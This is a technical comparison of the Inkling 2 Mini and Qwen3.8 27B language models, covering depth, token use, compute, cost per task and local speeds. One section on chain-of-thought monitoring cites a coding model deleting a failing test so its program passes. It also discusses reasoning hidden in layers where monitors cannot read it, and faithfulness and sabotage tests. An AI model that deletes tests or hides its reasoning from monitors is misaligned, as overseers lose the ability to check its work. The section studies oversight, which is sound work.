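*Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) argues more broadly for adding steps. It points out that leading models still have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. In its experiments, language models of a fixed width kept improving up to 128 layers, and greater depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The paper projects a gain of 3.1 times at 10²⁶, but this is much weaker evidence than the measured gain because it extrapolates over a factor of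 a million.

Vegesna and Dahal also caution that a model's number of layers can overstate its useful depth, because many layers change the result very little. They estimate the useful depth by converting each layer's output into a prediction, as if it were the last layer. They find the layer whose prediction is furthest from the model's final one, then the first layer after it whose prediction is close to the final one. Later layers add little. The same method could show whether Inkling 2 Mini's third pass changes the prediction much or mostly repeats the second.

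### Reasoning that does not appear in the text

A chain of thought lets people check what a model is doing. For example, a coding model that can't get its program to pass a test might write that it will delete the test, and then delete it. A person or a monitoring program that reads the chain of thought can catch this before the change goes through. If the model makes the decision entirely within its layers, there is nothing to read until it acts.

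All language models do some reasoning without writing it down, since they go through all their layers before writing each token. Qwen3.8 27B has 64 steps per token for this and Inkling 2 Mini has 48. By this rough measure, Inkling 2 Mini has no more room for unwritten reasoning than an ordinary dense model of similar total size.

The concern is more that looping could lead developers to build models that run many more steps. An ordinary model needs more memory for every layer its developers add, which discourages them from adding many. A looped model can go from 48 steps to 132 with the same stored parameters, though it needs more computation. Developers might well accept the extra computation if it improved scores.

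Vegesna and Dahal call the field's reliance on written reasoning "sub-optimal", partly because a model has to turn its intermediate results into language at every token. If they are right, companies will have a reason to move reasoning from the text into the model's layers, where it is harder to oversee.

For now, the amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down seems small. Even with three passes, the research model's time horizon without written reasoning was 37 seconds. Inkling 2 Mini writes about 152,000 tokens for an average task in the Intelligence Index. A model that can reason without writing still has to write down much of its work on a long task.

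Some models' reasoning can drift into fragments or shorthand that people can't follow, but Thinking Machines found that this did not happen as it added loops. That is only partly reassuring, because a legible chain of thought can still be incomplete. When the chain becomes shorter, the missing part could be routine arithmetic or the reason for a decision.

One test would be to give the model a hint that affects its answer and check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. If it did so less often at three passes than at one, looping would be making the chain of thought a less reliable guide to how the model reached its answer.

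The sabotage tests measure whether a model does harmful things when it has the opportunity. The research model did not do so more often with more loops. But a model can behave well and still be hard to monitor, so this result provides little evidence about the chain of thought.

The debate began before Inkling 2 Mini came out. In September there were rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a looped transformer and was hiding its reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questioned whether looping and hidden reasoning were related. A company can hide a chain of thought by not showing it to users, whether or not the model has loops.

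That can't happen with a model that people run on their own computers. Anyone who downloads Inkling 2 Mini can read everything it writes and record the numbers that pass between its layers, although those numbers are much harder to interpret than text. Thinking Machines has also released the variable-loop model, so outside researchers can repeat its experiments and try others, such as the one with hints.

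## Comparing output tokens and compute

Qwen3.8 27B wrote fewer output tokens than Inkling 2 Mini for the same score of 20, but it did more calculation. It therefore has better token efficiency and worse compute efficiency.

This is possible because Inkling 2 Mini needs much less calculation per token. Similarly, a van that takes a 38% longer route but burns a fifth as much fuel per kilometre uses about 28% as much fuel in total (1.38 / 5 ≈ 0.28).

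Token efficiency matters most to people who have to fit a long task into a context window or read a chain of thought. Compute efficiency has more effect on how many chips a company needs and how much electricity those chips use.

### Recalculating the gap in compute

Artificial Analysis compares the models' computation with a compute proxy, a rough measure that multiplies active parameters by tokens. The result is the number of times a model uses a parameter during an average task. With effective active parameters and output tokens, the calculation is:

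- Qwen3.8 27B: 27.0 billion × 110,000 = 2.97 quadrillion parameter uses
- Inkling 2 Mini: 5.4 billion × 152,000 = 0.82 quadrillion parameter uses

By this calculation Qwen3.8 27B used about 3.6 times as much compute as Inkling 2 Mini, but Artificial Analysis reports about 2.8 times. There is a similar discrepancy for Nanbeige4.3-33B, the other open-weight model with a score of 20.

| Model | Active parameters | Output tokens per task | Parameter uses per task | Ratio to Inkling 2 Mini | Ratio reported |
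|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 5.4 billion | 152,000 | 0.82 quadrillion | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27.0 billion | 110,000 | 2.97 quadrillion | 3.6 | about 2.8 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 158,000 | 5.21 quadrillion | 6.4 | about 5 |

Using Inkling 2 Mini's 3.1 billion unique active parameters instead would widen the gap with Qwen3.8 27B to about 6.3 times. That parameter count leaves out the extra passes, and the resulting gap is even further from the 2.8 times that Artificial Analysis reports.

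*Introducing Inkling-Small* (Thinking Machines, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for its charts. It multiplies active parameters by the average number of generated tokens and then by 2, since using a parameter usually takes one multiplication and one addition. This gives about 5.9 quadrillion operations per task for Qwen3.8 27B and 1.6 quadrillion for Inkling 2 Mini. The factor of 2 applies to both models, so the ratio is still 3.6.

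By this calculation, Inkling 2 Mini would use as much compute as Qwen3.8 27B only if it wrote about 550,000 tokens per task, five times as many as Qwen3.8 27B writes.

### How Artificial Analysis averages the tokens

Qwen3.8 27B generated 128 million tokens over the whole index. The nine tests involve 6,252 attempts in all, so a simple average would be about 20,500 tokens per attempt, far below the 110,000 per task that Artificial Analysis reports.

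The reported figure is much higher because it is a weighted average. According to its page for Qwen3.8 27B, Artificial Analysis multiplies the average output per task in each test by that test's share of the index. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 short questions and AA-Briefcase has 91 long assignments, but each test makes up 15% of the index. If a model wrote 10,000 more tokens on every task in either test, its weighted average would rise by 1,500 tokens. Its total output would rise by 30 million tokens if the test were AA-Omniscience, but by less than 1 million if it were AA-Briefcase.

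When a model attempts a task several times, Artificial Analysis counts the task once, but its definition doesn't specify whether it also excludes the tokens from the repeats. If it includes them, the average attempt uses fewer tokens than the published figures. Both models make the same number of attempts, so this affects the comparison between them much less.

### Possible reasons for the smaller reported gap

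Artificial Analysis reports a ratio of 2.8, but recalculating it from the token and parameter counts gives 3.6. Rounding in those counts can't explain the difference, because the recalculated ratio would still be between about 3.56 and 3.68.

Inkling 2 Mini's compute would have to be about 29% higher than in the table to get 2.8. The Nanbeige comparison implies about 27%, although the margin of error is wide because "about 5" is a rounded figure. Since the two discrepancies are similar, Artificial Analysis probably counts something extra for Inkling 2 Mini. The firm defines the proxy only as "active parameters × tokens", so the cause is unknown.

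Artificial Analysis may have used total output instead of the weighted average. Inkling 2 Mini would then need about 229 million tokens, 79% more than Qwen3.8 27B. That could happen if its answers were especially long in AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which account for 64% of the attempts but only 25% of the weight.

The proxy may also include input tokens, the text the model reads. Inkling 2 Mini would then again need 79% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B, but with input and output combined. The costs per task make this less likely. Subtracting the cost of output leaves about $0.51 for Inkling 2 Mini's input and $3.20 for Qwen3.8 27B's. At the lowest rates, which apply to text the provider has already processed, these amounts would buy at most about 34 million and 32 million tokens, respectively. If the same share of input qualified for the lower rate for both models, Inkling 2 Mini could have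 read only about 7% more than Qwen3.8 27B. The explanation would still work if a much larger share of Inkling 2 Mini's input qualified.

A third possibility is that Artificial Analysis used a different parameter count. A ratio of 2.8 would require about 7.0 billion active parameters for Inkling 2 Mini. The model runs 48 layer applications with 24 layers, and doubling its 3.4 billion unique active parameters for that reason would give 6.8 billion and ratios of 2.9 and 5.0. These ratios are close to both reported figures, but the doubling would be a mistake because the parameters outside the layers don't repeat. Artificial Analysis also uses the correct count of 5.4 billion elsewhere in the same article.

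Inkling 2 Mini used about 28% as much compute as Qwen3.8 27B by the open calculation and 36% as much by Artificial Analysis' own.

### Different tokenizers

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different developers' tokenizers split the same text differently. The word "unhelpful" might be one token in one tokenizer and three in another. Artificial Analysis generally uses the token counts each model's provider reports, without converting them to a common unit.

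The difference in the amount of text may therefore be smaller or larger than the 38% difference in tokens. If Inkling 2 Mini's tokenizer produced 10% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B's for the same text, its 152,000 tokens would correspond to about 138,000 of Qwen's, and the difference would shrink to 26%. If Inkling 2 Mini's tokens were longer on average, the difference would grow. Running the same sample of English text and code through both tokenizers would show how their token counts differ.

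The compute comparison doesn't need this correction, because a model does a full round of calculation for every token, however short. A tokenizer that produces more tokens for the same text therefore increases the compute used.

### Long runs and unsolved tasks

A few very long runs can raise an average a lot. If a model writes 50,000 tokens on each of nine tasks and 700,000 on a tenth, its average is 115,000, more than twice its usual output. The original Inkling had a similar pattern in AA-Briefcase, where Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a mean of 81 turns per task and a median of 49.

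Many of the longest runs may be failures, because a model that is stuck may keep trying until it reaches a limit on turns or time. In an older version of Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis found that its limits mainly stopped models stuck in an unsuccessful loop.

This matters a great deal at a score of 20, because both models fail most of the harder tasks. Qwen3.8 27B passed one of its 210 attempts (0.5%) in Terminal-Bench-Science, so almost all the text it wrote in that test was for failed attempts.

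AA-Briefcase also has a command for abandoning a task as impossible, which can save tokens. A model that used it early would write less than one that kept working, and would lose little if neither could solve the task. Part of the 38% difference could therefore come from how long each model works on tasks it can't complete. Separate token averages for solved and unsolved tasks would show how much.

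Token counts also depend on the version of the index. Inkling Small averaged about 24,000 tokens per task in July, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and about 37,000 on the version in use in November. The model hadn't changed, but the tasks had become longer.

### Qwen3.8 27B's long reasoning

Qwen3.8 27B had a reputation for overthinking, or reasoning for longer than a task requires, well before the comparison with Inkling 2 Mini. On the August index it wrote 160 million tokens, compared with a median of 43 million for open-weight models of similar size. It ranked 23rd of 135 models for the number of tokens it wrote.

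That comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the median includes models that don't reason before answering. The difference is much smaller on the current index, where Qwen3.8 27B's 128 million tokens are 36% above the median of 94.3 million. Long agentic tasks now make up more of the index, and they require a lot of output from most models.

The overthinking is easier to see on short tasks. When Willison asked Qwen3.8 27B to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes images in code, the model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning for a 3,223-token answer. This took 21 minutes, versus 137 seconds with reasoning off. This is only one prompt, but other users reported similar experiences, including half an hour of reasoning before the model wrote a simple game.

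A commenter in Hacker News' *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis* attributed the model's high token use partly to its xhigh default.

Qwen3.8 27B runs its layers only once per token, so it does more calculation on a hard problem mainly by writing more. Qubrid, an AI vendor, compared the model's configuration with that of its predecessor, Qwen3.6 27B, and found the architecture essentially unchanged. Alibaba therefore improved the model without increasing the calculation per token, while Thinking Machines increased it by adding loops.

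Inkling 2 Mini used 38% more output tokens per task than Qwen3.8 27B, which people criticize for writing too much. It used less compute only because it has fewer active parameters.

### Why effort curves are better than single points

A model's token count at one effort setting doesn't show how efficient the model is, because a developer can make almost any model write less and score lower. Thinking Machines' results for its first two Inkling models illustrate the problem:

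| Test | Inkling-Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | Rating of 1,269 with 23,000 tokens per task | Rating of 1,238 with 28,600 |
| τ³-Banking (customer support) | 15.5% with 5,100 tokens per task | 23.7% with 8,400 |

On GDPval-AA, Inkling-Small scored slightly higher with fewer tokens, so it was more token-efficient at these settings. On τ³-Banking, it generated 39% fewer tokens but scored much lower. It may have used its tokens less effectively or stopped too soon.

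Running each model at several effort settings produces a curve of its score against compute. If one model's curve is higher throughout, that model scores better at any given amount of compute. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how much compute the user is willing to use.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and Inkling-Small at five effort settings, from minimal to xhigh, and plotted their scores against compute. On Humanity's Last Exam, Inkling-Small scored higher than Inkling at every level of compute. The charts also include other developers' models, such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, but they show only the two Inkling models at multiple effort settings.

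Artificial Analysis has published enough results to plot a curve for Qwen3.8 27B. The table below shows estimated tokens per task, assuming they fall in proportion to the total, and the compute calculated from them as before.

| Reasoning effort | Score | Total output tokens | Estimated tokens per task | Compute, with Inkling 2 Mini as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh | 20 | 128 million | 110,000 | 3.6 |
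| medium | 18 | 89.3 million | 77,000 | 2.5 |
| low | 16 | 77.3 million | 66,000 | 2.2 |
| Off | 10 | 37.5 million | 32,000 | 1.1 |

Going from low to medium reasoning effort takes 12 million more tokens and adds two points, while going from medium to xhigh takes another 38.7 million to add two more. The scores are rounded, so the exact number of tokens per point is uncertain, but more reasoning clearly brings diminishing returns.

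By this estimate, turning reasoning off reduces Qwen3.8 27B's compute to about the same level as Inkling 2 Mini's, but it then scores only half as high as Inkling 2 Mini. This is stronger evidence of Inkling 2 Mini's compute efficiency than the comparison at xhigh alone.

The estimate for reasoning off is probably too low. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B* gives a cost of $4.63 per task with reasoning off and $3.53 at xhigh, even though the model generates far fewer tokens with reasoning off. The extra cost must come from input. Without reasoning, the model may take more steps and reprocess its earlier work more often, which the output token count doesn't include.

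Artificial Analysis' launch article reports results for Inkling 2 Mini at only one setting, and results at a second could change the token comparison considerably. For example, if the model scored 19 at a lower setting with 110,000 tokens, it would match Qwen3.8 27B's token use and be only one point behind, a difference that chance could easily produce. If it scored 14 at that lower setting, its 38% higher token use would seem necessary to reach 20.

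### Whether looping leads to fewer tokens

Thinking Machines says looping lets Inkling 2 Mini "reach the right answer with fewer tokens", especially in tasks such as agentic coding. This seems to conflict with its 38% higher token use, but the company doesn't say what it is comparing the model with.

The claim is plausible if the comparison is with the same model without loops, which probably needed about 3.8 times as many tokens to match the looped version. If that ratio also held on the Intelligence Index, the unlooped version would write about 580,000 tokens per task. Looping would then have removed almost three-quarters of those tokens and still left Inkling 2 Mini writing more than Qwen3.8 27B. Thinking Machines has not reported such a test on the index, so the size of the reduction there is a guess.

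The claim does not hold in general for other models with the same score. Qwen3.8 27B wrote 28% fewer tokens than Inkling 2 Mini. Nanbeige4.3-33B wrote 4% more, but that difference is too small to be much evidence about looping.

The claim is also about reaching the right answer, whereas the average includes failed attempts. Inkling 2 Mini could use few tokens on the tasks it solves and many on the others. It could also use tokens more efficiently in coding, which makes up only a quarter of the index, than in the other categories.

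Inkling 2 Mini's long output may have more to do with how Thinking Machines trained its second generation of models. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports an average of about 150,000 tokens per task for Inkling 2 Small, nearly the same as for Mini. The first-generation Inkling Small averaged about 37,000. From Inkling Small to Inkling 2 Small, token use roughly quadrupled and the score rose from 13 to 31.

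Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort has a similar score to Inkling 2 Small but averages only about 31,000 output tokens. It could still use more compute, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the proxy because the company doesn't publish the model's number of active parameters.

Mini learned from a larger internal Inkling model in the last part of its training, so it may have picked up that model's lengthy reasoning. If so, looping would have reduced a token count that the rest of the training had raised. Thinking Machines could test this by publishing the token use of the looped and unlooped versions on the same tasks, at settings that give equal scores.

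### What the compute estimate leaves out

The estimate counts each use of a parameter but omits the work of comparing a token with earlier ones. Qwen3.8 27B compares each token with all the earlier ones in only 16 of its layers. Inkling 2 Mini could do so up to 48 times per token, depending on how many of its layers use full attention. It doesn't necessarily do three times as much of this work, because the compute per comparison also depends on the layer's design. But on very long tasks, its real advantage in compute may be smaller than 3.6 times.

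A proxy that counts only output also leaves out a large amount of input. In an agentic test, the model usually receives the whole history again at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, the model receives one unit at the first step, two at the second and so on. The total is 105 units over 14 steps and 2,080 units over 64 steps, about 20 times as much.

The Decoder reports that Qwen3.8 Max took 64 steps per task on GDPval-AA instead of 14, and that its input tokens grew 15-fold (*Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*).

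Providers avoid much of this work by saving the results of earlier calculations, so counting every input token in full would greatly overstate the compute. Leaving out input would understate it, because the model has to process each new file or command result at least once. Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B may differ in how much input they process as well as how much output they generate.

The proxy also counts every parameter use equally, although chips that support 4-bit calculations can do them with less energy and time than 16-bit calculations. Inkling 2 Mini stores most of its parameters in 4 bits, so its advantage in practice could be larger than the proxy's estimate. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B may get some of the same benefit.

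This calculation leaves out memory. Inkling 2 Small has 17 billion active parameters, so at 150,000 tokens per task it makes about 2.55 quadrillion parameter uses. That is 14% less than Qwen3.8 27B, for a score 11 points higher. But Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion total parameters, far too many for an ordinary personal computer. The Hacker News commenter who mentioned the xhigh default also described Qwen3.8 27B as "just perfect" for people whose machines have plenty of computing power but little memory. For them, a model that does more calculation with fewer stored parameters can be the better choice. Inkling 2 Mini uses less compute than Qwen3.8 27B and needs about as much memory at the same precision.

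## Working out cost and time per task

Through the makers' own services, an average Intelligence Index task costs $0.59 with Inkling 2 Mini and $3.53 with Qwen3.8 27B. Most of the cost is for text the models read, and about a tenth is for text they write.

### What the $0.59 pays for

AI services usually price three kinds of token separately. Output tokens cost the most because the model produces them one after another. New input tokens are cheaper because the model can process many at once. Cache hits, which are input tokens the service has already processed and saved, cost the least. According to Artificial Analysis, Thinking Machines charges $0.50 per million output tokens, $0.15 per million new input tokens and $0.015 per million cache hits for Inkling 2 Mini.

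At these prices, the 152,000 output tokens in an average task cost about $0.08 (0.152 × $0.50). The other $0.51 is for input, which is mostly earlier work that the model receives again at each step of a long task.

The $0.51 would buy the 34 million tokens estimated earlier if they were all cache hits, but only about 3.4 million if they were all new. The actual number of tokens must be in between, because each task starts with new text and later steps mostly repeat it.

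A log from a home server gives an idea of the likely mix of cached input, uncached input and output tokens. The server, described in *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency* (2026), ran Qwen3.8 27B on two RTX 5090 graphics cards. In one day it processed about 224 million input tokens, of which 182 million (81%) were cache hits, and generated 2.25 million output tokens. With the same share of cache hits, Inkling 2 Mini's $0.51 would buy about 12.8 million input tokens, or 84 for every output token. The home server's ratio was about 100 to 1, so the estimate is plausible.

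Caching cuts the cost of the task from about $2 to $0.59. Without it, the 12.8 million input tokens alone would cost $1.91. Halving the model's output would save only $0.04.

The blended prices on comparison sites can be misleading for this kind of work. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling (Xhigh) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* bases its blended price on seven cached and two new input tokens for every output token. At that ratio, 152,000 output tokens and the accompanying input would cost about $0.14 with Inkling 2 Mini, less than a quarter of the actual cost.

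### Why Qwen3.8 27B costs six times as much

Alibaba's prices for Qwen3.8 27B work out to about $3 per million output tokens and $0.10 per million cache hits. Both are at least six times what Thinking Machines charges for Inkling 2 Mini. The 110,000 output tokens cost about $0.33. The remaining $3.20 covers at most 32 million input tokens, even if all of them are cache hits.

At Thinking Machines' prices, Qwen3.8 27B's 110,000 output tokens and 32 million cache hits would cost about $0.54, slightly less than Inkling 2 Mini's $0.59. The result would be different if much of Qwen3.8 27B's input was new. But the sixfold gap in cost seems to come mainly from the price per token rather than the number of tokens.

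Qwen3.8 27B has a higher price than Inkling 2 Mini partly because it applies five times as many parameters to each token. But companies also set prices to attract customers or make a profit, and other companies can offer the same open-weight model for more or less. Artificial Analysis lists Inkling Small at $0.20 per task from Thinking Machines and $0.29 from DeepInfra, which is 45% more. A host for Qwen3.8 27B would have to charge about a sixth of Alibaba's prices to match Inkling 2 Mini's cost.

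A listed price of zero doesn't necessarily mean a service is free. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* listed $0.00 for both input and output and called this "competitively priced". The page gave no speed or cost per task, so there was probably no hosted service to measure yet.

People who run a model at home pay for the hardware and electricity instead. The home server draws about 500 watts at full load, so a full day at that load would use 12 kilowatt-hours. That electricity would cost about $2.20 at the average US household rate of $0.1844 per kilowatt-hour. The same day's tokens would cost at least $29 at Alibaba's prices for Qwen3.8 27B. The two graphics cards cost much more than the electricity, and the owner recovers that cost only by using them heavily.

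### How Artificial Analysis calculates the minutes

To get the time per task, Artificial Analysis divides a model's average output tokens by the end-to-end speed of the service. This speed is the number of output tokens divided by the total time for a request, including the wait for the first token. The published times therefore imply these speeds:

- Inkling 2 Mini: 152,000 tokens / (9.0 × 60 seconds) ≈ 281 tokens per second
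- Qwen3.8 27B: 110,000 tokens / (38.2 × 60 seconds) ≈ 48 tokens per second

Inkling 2 Mini's service was 5.9 times as fast per token. It had 38% more to write, so it finished 4.2 times as fast.

The calculation doesn't include the time that other programs take. If a coding task involved running tests for ten minutes, Inkling 2 Mini would take 19.0 minutes in total and Qwen3.8 27B would take 48.2 minutes, so Inkling 2 Mini would be only 2.5 times as fast.

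### How much of the speed comes from the host

The same model can run at very different speeds, so the models' designs may explain less of the speed ratio of 5.9 than its closeness to the ratio of 5.0 in active parameters suggests. Qwen3.8 27B's time fell from 38.2 to 27.9 minutes in the two weeks to 4 December, which implies that its speed rose from 48 to 66 tokens per second. The model was the same, so the service must have become faster.

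The home server was even faster, generating 141 tokens per second for each of eight simultaneous requests, almost three times the speed of the hosted service in November. At that rate, Qwen3.8 27B would generate its average output in 13 minutes. However, the server used a copy of the model compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, and Alibaba may use a more precise, slower version.

A host also has to choose between serving each customer quickly and serving many at once. *Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10* (Anand D N, 2026) reports tests of this on Nvidia's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark desktop computer. Inkling 2 Mini wrote 101 tokens per second when handling a single request. With four requests at once, it wrote 195.7 tokens per second in total, or about 49 per request. A busy service might accept the lower speed because it gets almost twice as much work from the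 same chip. Thinking Machines may have had few customers for Inkling 2 Mini when Artificial Analysis measured it for an article on launch day, so the model may run more slowly when the service is busier.

Differences between commercial hosts are often smaller. For the original Inkling at xhigh effort, Artificial Analysis gives times of 7.2 minutes at Modal, 7.4 at DeepInfra and 8.8 at Together AI. Thinking Machines, which developed Inkling, was slower than all three. Modal also runs Inkling at a lower precision than DeepInfra, so the two hosts don't serve exactly the same version of the model.

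Much of Inkling 2 Mini's lead probably comes from its smaller number of active parameters, but the size of the lead also depends on the hosts. To separate the two effects, one host would have to run both models on the same chips with the same number of users. Running both models on a personal computer with a single user comes closer to this.

### Why memory limits speed on a local machine

A model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the prompt, many tokens at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the chip can calculate. It then generates its answer one token at a time. Willison explains that the speed of this second stage depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from memory.

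For each new token, the chip has to read all the parameters that the token uses. A host with 50 users can read a parameter once and use it for 50 tokens. A computer with one user reads it for a single token, and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The maximum speed is therefore:

memory bandwidth / data read per token

Thinking Machines used this method for the theoretical speeds in its launch charts. It assumed one request at a time, 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter and a bandwidth of 614GB per second. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) lists this as the bandwidth of an M5 Max MacBook Pro. Under these assumptions, Inkling 2 Mini reads 10.8GB per token (5.4 billion parameters × 2 bytes) and Qwen3.8 27B reads 54GB.

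The lab assumed 16 bits per weight, which makes the gap larger than most home users would see. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B takes up about 17GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, so the chip would read less than a third as much per token as it would at 16 bits.

Inkling 2 Mini gains less from low precision because everything except its experts stays at 16 bits. Each of the 48 layer applications uses a sixteenth of about 1.0 billion expert parameters, which adds up to about 3.1 billion parameter uses per token. At an average of just under 5 bits, these expert uses take about 1.8GB. The other 2.3 billion uses, at 16 bits, take about 4.6GB, so a rough estimate of the total is 6.4GB per token.

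| At 614GB per second | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Data read per token, 16-bit | 10.8GB | 54GB |
| Maximum speed, 16-bit | 57 tokens per second | 11 tokens per second |
| Time for average output, 16-bit | 45 minutes | 161 minutes |
| Data read per token, low precision | about 6.4GB | about 17GB |
| Maximum speed, low precision | 96 tokens per second | 36 tokens per second |
| Time for average output, low precision | 26 minutes | 51 minutes |

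Inkling 2 Mini would finish 3.6 times as fast as Qwen3.8 27B at 16 bits, but only about 1.9 times as fast with the files people are likely to use.

Real speeds are usually lower than these limits. An RTX 5090 has a bandwidth of 1.8TB per second, so it could generate at most about 106 tokens per second with a 17GB copy of Qwen3.8 27B. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4*, the page for one compressed copy, lists a measured speed of 80.6 tokens per second.

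### How a drafter speeds up writing

A drafter is a small model that predicts the next few tokens, which the main model then checks all at once. Checking several tokens takes little more time than generating one, because the chip reads the main model's parameters only once for all of them.

In Anand D N's setup, the drafter proposes seven tokens at a time. Inkling 2 Mini keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. One pass therefore produces four tokens if it accepts three guesses, and one token if it rejects the first. Because the main model approves or replaces every token, a drafter can speed up generation without reducing the quality of the output.

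The GB10's memory bandwidth is 273GB per second, which would limit Inkling 2 Mini to about 43 tokens per second by the estimate above. Anand D N reached 101 tokens per second with a drafter.

Thinking Machines supplies a drafter with Inkling 2 Mini. A 1.41GB drafter for Qwen3.8 27B raised its speed on an RTX 5090 from 81.6 to 155.8 tokens per second, according to Hugging Face. Qwen3.8 27B can also predict several tokens ahead by itself, but the separate drafter was 13.8% faster and used a quarter as much memory.

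Drafting may help Qwen3.8 27B more than Inkling 2 Mini. A dense model like Qwen3.8 27B uses the same parameters to check eight tokens as to write one. In a mixture of experts like Inkling 2 Mini, the eight tokens may go to different experts, so the chip may have to read up to 64 experts in a layer instead of 8.

### Measured speeds on home computers

One direct comparison contradicts the theory. RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Mini* lists home measurements from an RX 9070 XT, a graphics card with 16GB of memory, on which Inkling 2 Mini wrote 20.8 tokens per second and Qwen3.8 27B wrote 25.6. Both models were compressed to about 3 bits and ran in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. At those speeds, Inkling 2 Mini would take 122 minutes to write its average output and Qwen3.8 27B would take 72.

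The software is the likely cause, since the test used a version of llama.cpp from the day Inkling 2 Mini came out. On the same card, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, reached 142 tokens per second. If speed were inversely proportional to active parameters, Inkling 2 Mini would reach about 79 tokens per second.

Later results support this explanation. RigBase's *Can my rig run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026) lists an RTX 3090 at 152 tokens per second without a drafter, using a modified version of llama.cpp. That is more than twice the speed RigBase lists for the newer RTX 4090 with different software. EXO Labs, which worked with Thinking Machines on running the model locally, reported increasing its speed from 30 to 210 tokens per second in about a day.

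The table below adds results from other sources. RigBase's *Apple M3 Max 40-core 128GB (oMLX oQ4e + MTP)* (2026) covers an older MacBook chip. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests of small desktop computers by the review site StorageReview. AMD published figures for its own products. Minutes per task is the time each model needs to write its average output at the measured speed.

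| Model and machine | Tokens per second | Minutes per task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inkling 2 Mini** | | | |
| RX 9070 XT, early software | 20.8 | 122 | RigBase |
| M5 Pro Mac mini, no drafter | 30.0 | 85 | RigBase |
| RTX 4090, no drafter | 59.7 | 42 | RigBase |
| M3 Max, drafting | 59.5 to 74.5 | 34 to 43 | RigBase |
| M5 Ultra Mac Studio, drafting | 83.4 | 30 | RigBase |
| GB10, drafting | 101 | 25 | Anand D N |
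| RTX 3090, no drafter | 152 | 17 | RigBase |
| **Qwen3.8 27B** | | | |
| Corsair V20C | 19.8 | 93 | Voltgrid News |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | up to 24.5 | 75 | AMD |
| RX 9070 XT | 25.6 | 72 | RigBase |
| Radeon AI PRO R9700 | up to 51.8 | 35 | AMD |
| RTX 5090, no drafter | 80.6 | 23 | Hugging Face |
| RTX 5090, drafting | 155.8 | 12 | Hugging Face |

The times range from 17 to 122 minutes for Inkling 2 Mini and from 12 to 93 minutes for Qwen3.8 27B, so the choice of machine and software can matter more than the choice of model. Inkling 2 Mini seems to have the advantage on small desktop computers with relatively slow memory. It runs at 101 tokens per second on a GB10, compared with about 20 to 25 for Qwen3.8 27B on similar machines.

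The times also leave out the processing of input tokens. At the home server's cache hit rate, Inkling 2 Mini would have to process about 2.4 million uncached input tokens in an average task. Anand D N's machine took 9.7 seconds to process a 32,000-token prompt, so at that speed it would need about 12 minutes for 2.4 million tokens. This would increase the total time for the task from 25 minutes to about 37.

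### Memory for the model and its context

Inkling 2 Mini's 20GB file stores most of the parameters in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, and the last four layers in MXFP8, an 8-bit format. RigBase recommends about 24GB of memory to run the model on a graphics card.

Quantization means storing parameters with fewer bits. Unsloth offers quantized copies of Inkling 2 Mini that need 17 to 18GB of memory at 4 bits, 13 to 15GB at 3 bits and 10 to 11GB at 2 bits. Qwen3.8 27B needs almost the same amount at 4 bits, about 17GB.

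A model also needs memory for its context. As it reads and writes, each attention layer saves numbers for every token, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. These numbers are called the KV cache, and they can take up many gigabytes in a long task.

Qwen3.8 27B uses relatively little memory for long texts because only its 16 full-attention layers have a cache that grows with the text. The quantized copy on Hugging Face fits on a 32GB RTX 5090 with the full context of 262,144 tokens.

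Looping can increase the memory that Inkling 2 Mini needs for its context, because a repeated layer produces different numbers on each pass. If the model saves them all, its 12 looped layers need 36 sets of numbers per token and the whole model needs 48, twice as many as without loops. The model could avoid this by using one pass's numbers for all three passes, or by limiting how many earlier tokens some layers use. Looping saves memory on parameters, but long contexts may take up some of the memory saved.

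Inkling 2 Mini can handle long texts on home hardware. One setup in RigBase's collection supports a context of 458,752 tokens on two RTX 3090 cards with 24GB each. Anand D N's setup used 36% of the GB10's memory with a context of 131,072 tokens, which left room to keep Qwen3.8 27B loaded as well.

A large cache also slows writing, because the chip has to read it for every new token. On a DGX Spark with a context of about 200,000 tokens, Inkling 2 Mini wrote 47.2 tokens per second with an 8-bit cache and 28.3 with a 16-bit one. At about 950,000 tokens, it slowed to 18.4 even with the 8-bit cache (RigBase lists all three results).

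### Common mistakes in speed comparisons

A comparison can be unfair if one model is more heavily quantized than the other. In Unsloth's tests, its 4-bit copy of Inkling 2 Mini ranked the same next token first as the full-precision version 98.0% of the time, and a 2-bit copy did so 90.6% of the time. A fast result with the 2-bit copy is therefore weak evidence about the model that scored 20 at full precision.

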